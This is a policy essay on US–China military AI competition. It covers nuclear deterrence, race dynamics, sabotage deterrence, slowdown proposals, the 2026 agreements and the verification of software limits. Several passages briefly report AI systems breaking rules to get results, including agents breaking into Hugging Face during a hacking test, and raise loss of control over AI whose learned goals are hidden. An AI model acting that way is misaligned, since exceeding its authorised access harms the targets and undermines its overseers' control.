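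The calculation assumes that the researchers don't run short of chips and that the rival can't copy their results. Copying is hard to prevent. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and one study that Hatz reviewed concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if security were as tight as the Manhattan Project's.

Forecasts of when far more advanced AI could arrive have shifted sharply earlier. Estimates from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts implied an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. Its forecasters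 put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. These forecasts could lengthen again, but a government planning weapons for the 2030s can't ignore them.

### Finding every submarine and missile

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether AI could take that ability away.

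Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar, an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help an attacker find them by combining sonar with satellite images of a submarine's faint wake and measurements of the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic for the attacker.

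The advantage sometimes shifts towards the side hunting submarines. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could still move them inland. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States and Lake Qinghai for China.

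China also carries nuclear missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can read, and China has shown the launchers at parades. Software could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard. But China could cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive the launchers faster or destroy the satellites, and most of these measures would not require AI as good as the attacker's.

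Even very accurate targeting would leave a large risk of nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. These figures assume that failures are independent, but one wrong assumption in the software could save dozens of launchers at once. No test before the attack would be realistic enough to fully rule that out.

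Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think even a few surviving weapons would deter any sane government. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war as well as to deter one, and by that reasoning losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI let an attacker destroy 98 percent of 300 warheads, six would remain. Six would probably be enough to deter an attack in peacetime, but leaders who were sure a nuclear war was about to start might take the risk of attacking first.

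### Blocking the missiles or the launch order

An attacker might try to shoot down the missiles that survived its attack. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit them as they flew at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, though rivals would hide the data needed to train it. Rivals could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a country could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities in advance.

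Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that most of these obstacles are matters of cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, defence costs more than attack when a $10 million interceptor is needed to stop a $1 million missile, but it would cost less if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000.

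That example depends on a hundredfold saving. A tenfold one would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult on Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies. Research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so the saving would be only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects AI to reduce production costs too, since they include engineers' time and expensive testing, but they would have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths to reach his tenfold figure.

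A cyber attack on the networks that carry launch orders would need far less hardware. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, and an attacker would have to disable a rival's equivalent network without warning. Governments can disconnect the most important computers from other networks, and Fearon suggests backing up encryption with random codes printed on paper. The effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim repaired its systems. Some countries have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.

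Winter-Levy is least sure about cyber of these routes. Outsiders don't know what flaws nuclear networks contain, and AI is already good at finding flaws. It would make sense for any nuclear power to review its networks now, whatever its view of superintelligence.

### Ideas arrive faster than factories

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence could speed up all future military research and produce a weapon nobody has thought of. Because the weapon is unknown, no one can test that claim against a particular defence. But Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers and trained troops, and that people in different organisations have to agree on thousands of small decisions.

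A decisive advantage depends on whether the leading country can turn its AI into weapons faster than its rival can adapt. A sudden advantage is most likely to come from better software for analysing intelligence the leading country already collects, because its rival might not notice the improvement. The rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to respond.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea still can't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though their combined economic output is about a thousand times larger.

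Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it has more to lose from a rival's lead in AI than a nuclear-armed country does. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. A lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, which both militaries are planning for, even if that lead never threatened the survival of the United States or China.

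### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to reach superintelligence first. He feared that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. He also thought winning would be safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, an American company that was well ahead could use some of its lead time to make its AI safe, and Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks.

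Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China doing nothing while the United States builds something that could overthrow the Chinese government. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. And the plan works only if the winner uses its lead to improve safety, which Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump administration would do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that last problem mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

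Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5, each knows the other's, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 0. The follower can then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower chooses the lower safety level, and the leader has to reduce its own to stay ahead.

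The two sides stop lowering their safety levels when the leader's is 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. To win, the follower would have to lower its own safety level below 0.3. Winning would then be worth no more to it than losing, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If *e* were 1, meaning that the follower thought a rival's success was as bad as a disaster, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

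In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a longer lead increases safety, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the effect of other conditions. It gives average results when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

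| Conditions | Average chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, all capabilities known | 67% |
| The same, but *e* = 0.5 | 42% |
| The same as the first row, but five teams | 83% |
| The same as the first row, but nobody knows any team's capability | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but capabilities range from 0 to 3 | 30% |

The last row describes a race in which skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. Surprisingly, secrecy can discourage shortcuts, because teams that know exactly how close the race is can tell when a small one would win it.

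The model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are, that one team wins everything, and that nobody steals or sabotages another's work. Still, real companies behave a little like its teams. Miles Brundage, who also wrote a chapter for Perry World House, notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. A leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, so a long national lead over China would give the leading company little room to slow down.

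### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Eric Schmidt wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but he opposes a race for superintelligence. He, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in the desert would be visible from space and invite an attack. They think neither Washington nor Beijing will let the other reach superintelligence alone, because the country that did might use it against its rival or lose control of it.

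Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that discovered a threatening project could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the project to learn what to attack.
2. Secretly damage it, for instance by hacking the training process or getting an insider to tamper with the data.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant through computer networks.
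4. Bomb or fire missiles at the data centre.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think step 4 will probably never be necessary. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles but could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not keep out spies or hackers. To keep the standoff stable, they want each country to explain in advance what it would attack and why, keep its data centres away from cities, and allow some outside scrutiny of them.

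*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can both see and disrupt the other's projects. Better security could therefore make the standoff more dangerous. If hackers and insiders could no longer disrupt a project, the only remaining threat to it would be a missile strike, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

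Sabotage also lacks the clear threshold that nuclear deterrence has. Everyone would know that a nuclear weapon had gone off, but AI improves a little with every new model, and a data centre training a dangerous one looks much like any other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Pimpale expects sabotage to work only before the rival has trained its most capable systems, so by then it could be too late.

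The threat of sabotage may persuade a government not to announce a bid for world domination. But it would be a poor way to control ordinary competition between companies, which could produce the same AI without anyone taking a step that clearly warranted sabotage.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid a race altogether. They argue that the United States could lose it, that it could lead to war, and that either side could lose control of its AI. Loss of control is a danger because developers reward an AI for results during training, but training doesn't reveal what goals it has learned. Some systems already break rules to get those results. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

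Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. In public, China doesn't talk or act as though it is trying to build it first, and neither country has surrounded AI with the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who concludes that the story of a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the US government believes that story. The government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

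This is fairly good evidence that China had no large, open national effort like the one the American commission proposed. It is much weaker evidence about secret work, which would not show up in public statements. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be an odd way to pursue a lasting monopoly, and they are short of the chips they would need to overtake the Americans.

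China could change course quickly, though, and American talk of a race could prompt it to. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Chinese leaders who believe him have little reason to hold back.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals instead, by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. For example, it could make public promises, or train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A future president could break the promises, and the rewards for doing so might be enormous. But China wouldn't have to trust the United States completely. If Chinese leaders were already unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, a modest reassurance might stop them from starting a war to prevent one.

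### Would China slow down too?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead.

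The main strategic objection to a moratorium on AI development is that China would carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a voluntary moratorium because the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, are the ones militaries want most. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration uses the fear of losing ground to argue against regulating AI.

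This objection applies less strongly to Amodei's proposal than to a moratorium. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. Three 90-day waits would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept to their present pace, though they might slow down, because those that rely on distillation would have to wait for new American models. But if AI had already begun to speed up its own development in China, even one wait could lose much of the lead.

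China also has reasons to be careful. Neither its government nor the United States would gain anything if China lost control of an AI. During the Cold War, Washington shared information with Moscow about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer for both sides to have them. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods of controlling AI for the same reason, even without a treaty. Some of those methods might also make Chinese AI more useful to the PLA, so Washington would have to choose which to share.

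These replies are strongest for short delays and shared safety research, whose risks the United States could accept even if China did nothing in return. They are much weaker for a long halt, because a country that stopped for years would be relying on its rival to stop too, and would need a way to check whether it had.

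## What limits have the two countries accepted, and can they be checked?

The United States and China have accepted very few limits on military AI, and neither has a reliable way to check that the other keeps them. Both governments have said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two presidents agreed at a meeting in November 2026 on a similar rule for major military operations, but China's published account of the meeting doesn't mention one. The two countries have also promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

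These promises could help prevent misunderstandings if both sides use the channel, but they will do little to slow the competition. Checking a limit on the software inside weapons would require inspections that neither military is likely to allow, so the most practical limits are on behaviour the other side can see, such as how close a drone flies to a ship.

### The nuclear pledge of 2024

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this from the White House summary, and the same point appears in China's official summary.

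The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI for early warning or to hunt for the other side's launchers. As far as outsiders know, neither government wanted a machine to make that decision, so neither gave anything up by making the pledge. It still had some diplomatic value, because the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022 and China had held back for two more years.

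### The dialogue and the incident channel

Before September 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these discussions as part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit.

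*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text does not use the term. China's summary of the summit said that "AI must be kept under human control".

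Neither text defines an incident. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington might well want to explain that nobody had ordered it. A false intelligence report, like the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, is a harder case, because disclosing it would mean admitting a failure China might never have noticed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

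China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries had also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Neither government appears to have announced a signing since. The two countries signed similar memoranda in 2014, on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour at sea and in the air.

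In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were still due a week later. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced that the separate dialogue met that month.

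### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television the day after the meeting. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. American diplomats gave a third version at UN talks in Geneva that week, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

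| Account | What it says | What it would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bessent | People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, however small |
| Bessent, in the same sentence | SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions only |
| Bessent, later in the interview | Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | The start of a large operation |
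| American diplomats in Geneva | The presidents discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons | Nothing, since a discussion is not a commitment |
| Xinhua | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general |

A military could obey one of Bessent's versions while breaking another. For example, a general might order an attack on a fleet, after which 500 drones choose their own targets for six hours. The attack would satisfy his last version because a person launched it, but it would break his first because the drones made hundreds of military decisions without anyone's involvement.

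"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the importance of the target. Sinking one ship takes little force but could start a war. Most cyber attacks would probably not count as major, although one that shut down a port might matter more than an air strike. Defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles presumably remain legal under any reading, because no navy would give them up.

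"Involved" is even looser, because it could describe a person in the loop, on the loop or out of it, including someone who only switched the weapon on. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, so Bessent's wording might add nothing to what American commanders already have to do.

Xi may well have agreed with Bessent's general point, since Beijing has often said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions. But Xinhua presents human control as something Xi called for, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole. PLA officers get no instructions from a promise that appears only in an American television interview. Trump and Xi could fix this by publishing a joint text when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

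The Treasury is also an odd choice to lead on a military question. Bessent and He Lifeng manage economic relations, and neither commands troops. If the incident channel runs between their offices, an urgent warning about a drone would have to pass through two bureaucracies before reaching an officer who could act on it.

### Declarations and summits

Before these bilateral talks, the United States had tried to set standards that many countries could accept. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and released a revised version that November. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. They promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear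 decisions, but the revised one left that out. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI the same month. At the first, in The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action", which the United States endorsed and China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did so.

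The United States had been the main sponsor of voluntary standards, but by 2026 it was no longer willing to sign a new set. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The shrinking list of signatures doesn't necessarily mean that militaries behave worse.

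### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The only talks that could have led to a binding treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately or cause needless suffering, and in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Every decision needs consensus, so any member can block it.

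A group of government experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, the group's final report was much weaker than earlier drafts, though a record number of countries now supported negotiating binding rules. The convention's members began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, but a majority supported a slower plan to finish one by 2028.

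Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that plan shrank. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he gives the specific wording. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main commitments in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

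The conference adopted that version. Countries will spend two years developing an instrument that may not be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to settle which weapons international law already forbids and which it allows but could regulate. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could also view it negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

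Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegates were seeking a text that everyone could accept. The Americans still resisted a binding treaty, as did Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In late 2025, the United States had also joined Russia in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported.

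Bot Mutiny reports that China was among the countries willing to accept a new protocol. This would restrict China less than it seems, because China defines the weapons it wants to ban narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the convention, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and learns to exceed what its makers intended. A weapon seems to need all five features to be banned. The ban would then not cover a drone that hunts ships on its own but has an off switch, and few militaries would want a weapon without an off switch.

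| Effort | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Binding UN rules, November 2026 | Resisted | Willing, with a narrow definition |

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable, but the United States, China and Russia joined neither. If the three also stayed out of a new treaty, it would not bind the United States or China in a war over Taiwan.

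### Why software is so hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control worked partly because missiles are large. The United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, and inspectors could visit a base and compare what they saw with the official list. Building a new silo took months, which gave the other side time to notice.

Software has none of these advantages. An engineer can copy a targeting program onto thousands of drones in an afternoon, and nobody outside can see the difference. Suppose a drone's program lets it fire only if it has found a target and an operator has approved. Deleting the second condition turns the drone into an autonomous weapon, but it looks the same, flies the same way and still has its radio. A country might not need to delete anything, because many weapons already have an automatic mode that an operator can switch on.

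Random inspections could detect violations, but the results would be useful for only about a day. If a country had secretly removed the approval step from 100 of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examined 200 at random would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But the country could instead wait until the inspectors had left and then remove the step from all 10,000 with an update.

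Inspectors would also learn too much. To confirm how a drone picks its targets, they would have to study its software, and they might then discover which decoys fool it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because the openness needed to detect cheating may also let an enemy learn how to win.

### What could be checked

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that investigators check the record of an attack afterwards instead of inspecting the weapon beforehand. Each weapon would keep a sealed log of its sensor data and its operator's orders. The military would keep the log secret but give an international body its hash, a short code calculated from the log. Changing even one character of the log would produce a different hash. If someone later accused the country of an autonomous attack, it could show investigators the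 log, and they could confirm from the hash that nobody had edited it.

A hash proves that a log has not changed since the military submitted it, but not that the log was true to begin with. If an operator pressed "approve" 300 times in an hour without looking, the log would still show a human approval each time. A government could also refuse to open its logs, or leave some weapons out of the system. The method would therefore work best between countries that want to prove their innocence after an accident, and much less well against a government determined to cheat.

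Other proposals involve counting computer chips. A data centre with 100,000 leading chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, so satellites could help to find it, and inspectors could count the chips inside. This might make it possible to check a limit on training the largest AI models. It wouldn't help to check limits on drones, because a drone's software can run on a chip that uses a few watts.

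Governments can also limit behaviour that the other side can observe. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that countries agree to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles and autonomous systems out of certain areas, and to mark those systems so that others can recognise them. Radar can detect a drone in a forbidden zone regardless of what software it runs. Such rules would not restrict most military AI, but they would apply to the encounters most likely to cause an accident.

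Ordinary spying will probably remain the main way to check compliance, along with public documents such as the PLA's procurement notices. The two governments could build trust with little effort if each published slightly more about its testing rules.

### What a hotline can do

Lonergan assesses the 2026 agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they lack verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They aim to prevent a war that neither side intends, without changing the balance of power. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for evidence of how well they work.

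During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and decode. The two governments set up a teleprinter hotline the next year. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. American aircraft flew towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help the ship, not join the war.

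That message worked because Johnson knew why the aircraft were flying and the Soviets could watch where they went. Both conditions may be missing in an AI incident. If a group of drones suddenly turned towards a Chinese ship, American officers might need hours to find out why, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them when they said they didn't know. A hotline would still help, especially if the Americans could say they had ordered the drones home and China could see them leave.

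In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went further than the hotline by agreeing on a list of events that required a warning. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems. The new AI channel has no such list. It would be sensible for the United States and China to write one at the first session of the dialogue, and they could do so without revealing anything about how their software works.

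The closest model for drones is probably the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. For years, American and Soviet warships had been colliding and aiming their guns at each other. The agreement required captains to keep a safe distance and stop simulating attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common. A captain can see a gun turning towards him without the help of inspectors, and could also detect a drone that came within an agreed distance or locked its targeting radar onto his ship. Such a rule could also prevent confrontations between the two countries' patrol drones, because engineers could write the minimum distance into the software.

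Voluntary measures can also become stricter over time. In 1975 European countries, the United States and Canada agreed to give notice of large military exercises. In 1986 they added inspections that a host country could not refuse. The change took 11 years and required a new Soviet leader, so it isn't a precedent for quick progress.

The record between the United States and China is worse. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China tends to suspend communication to show its anger, so it may not answer the line in the kind of crisis the line exists for.

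Besides anger, China has a strategic reason to be wary of crisis hotlines. Some Chinese analysts compare them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, because American forces may sail closer to China's coast if they know that a phone call can end any confrontation. The Soviet Union had less reason to worry about this because its navy followed American ships just as closely. An AI channel might avoid the problem if it dealt only with malfunctions, because neither side wants those.

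### Would limits bind only the United States?

Opponents of limits argue that only the United States would keep them. Its military has lawyers, Congress can demand documents, and employees leak to reporters. If the Pentagon secretly broke a promise about autonomous weapons, somebody would probably reveal it. The PLA faces no independent courts or press, so China could sign the same promise, ignore it and gain an advantage that stayed hidden until a war began.

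China's record gives this argument some support. In September 2015, Xi stood beside President Obama and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later installed missiles there. On the same visit, the two presidents promised that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had started before the promise. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

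The hacking case also shows that outsiders can sometimes check a promise about software. Private companies investigating the break-ins could detect both the lull and its end because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers. But outsiders would have no similar evidence of a changed line of code in a PLA drone until the drone attacked something.

Supporters of restraint can reply that the present commitments give China almost nothing to exploit. An American president would want to keep control of nuclear weapons even if China did not, and an incident channel doesn't take weapons away from either country. Bessent said that the Shenzhen agreement has "nothing to do with competition". The PLA's leaders also have reason to keep people in charge, since they hesitate to trust even their officers with independent decisions.

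The United States would not necessarily keep an agreement more faithfully than China. It resisted binding rules in Geneva when China was willing to discuss them, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Leaks make American cheating easier to discover than Chinese cheating, but they can't expose a violation of a rule as vague as "a human being involved".

The objection is much stronger against a strict ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Taiwan's defenders would need such weapons most when Chinese jamming had cut their radio links. If they obeyed the ban and the PLA did not, they could lose the first days of a war, and proof of Chinese cheating would arrive too late to help. A rule about how close patrol drones may come to ships in peacetime carries far less risk, because either side could detect a violation within minutes and stop following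 the rule the same day.
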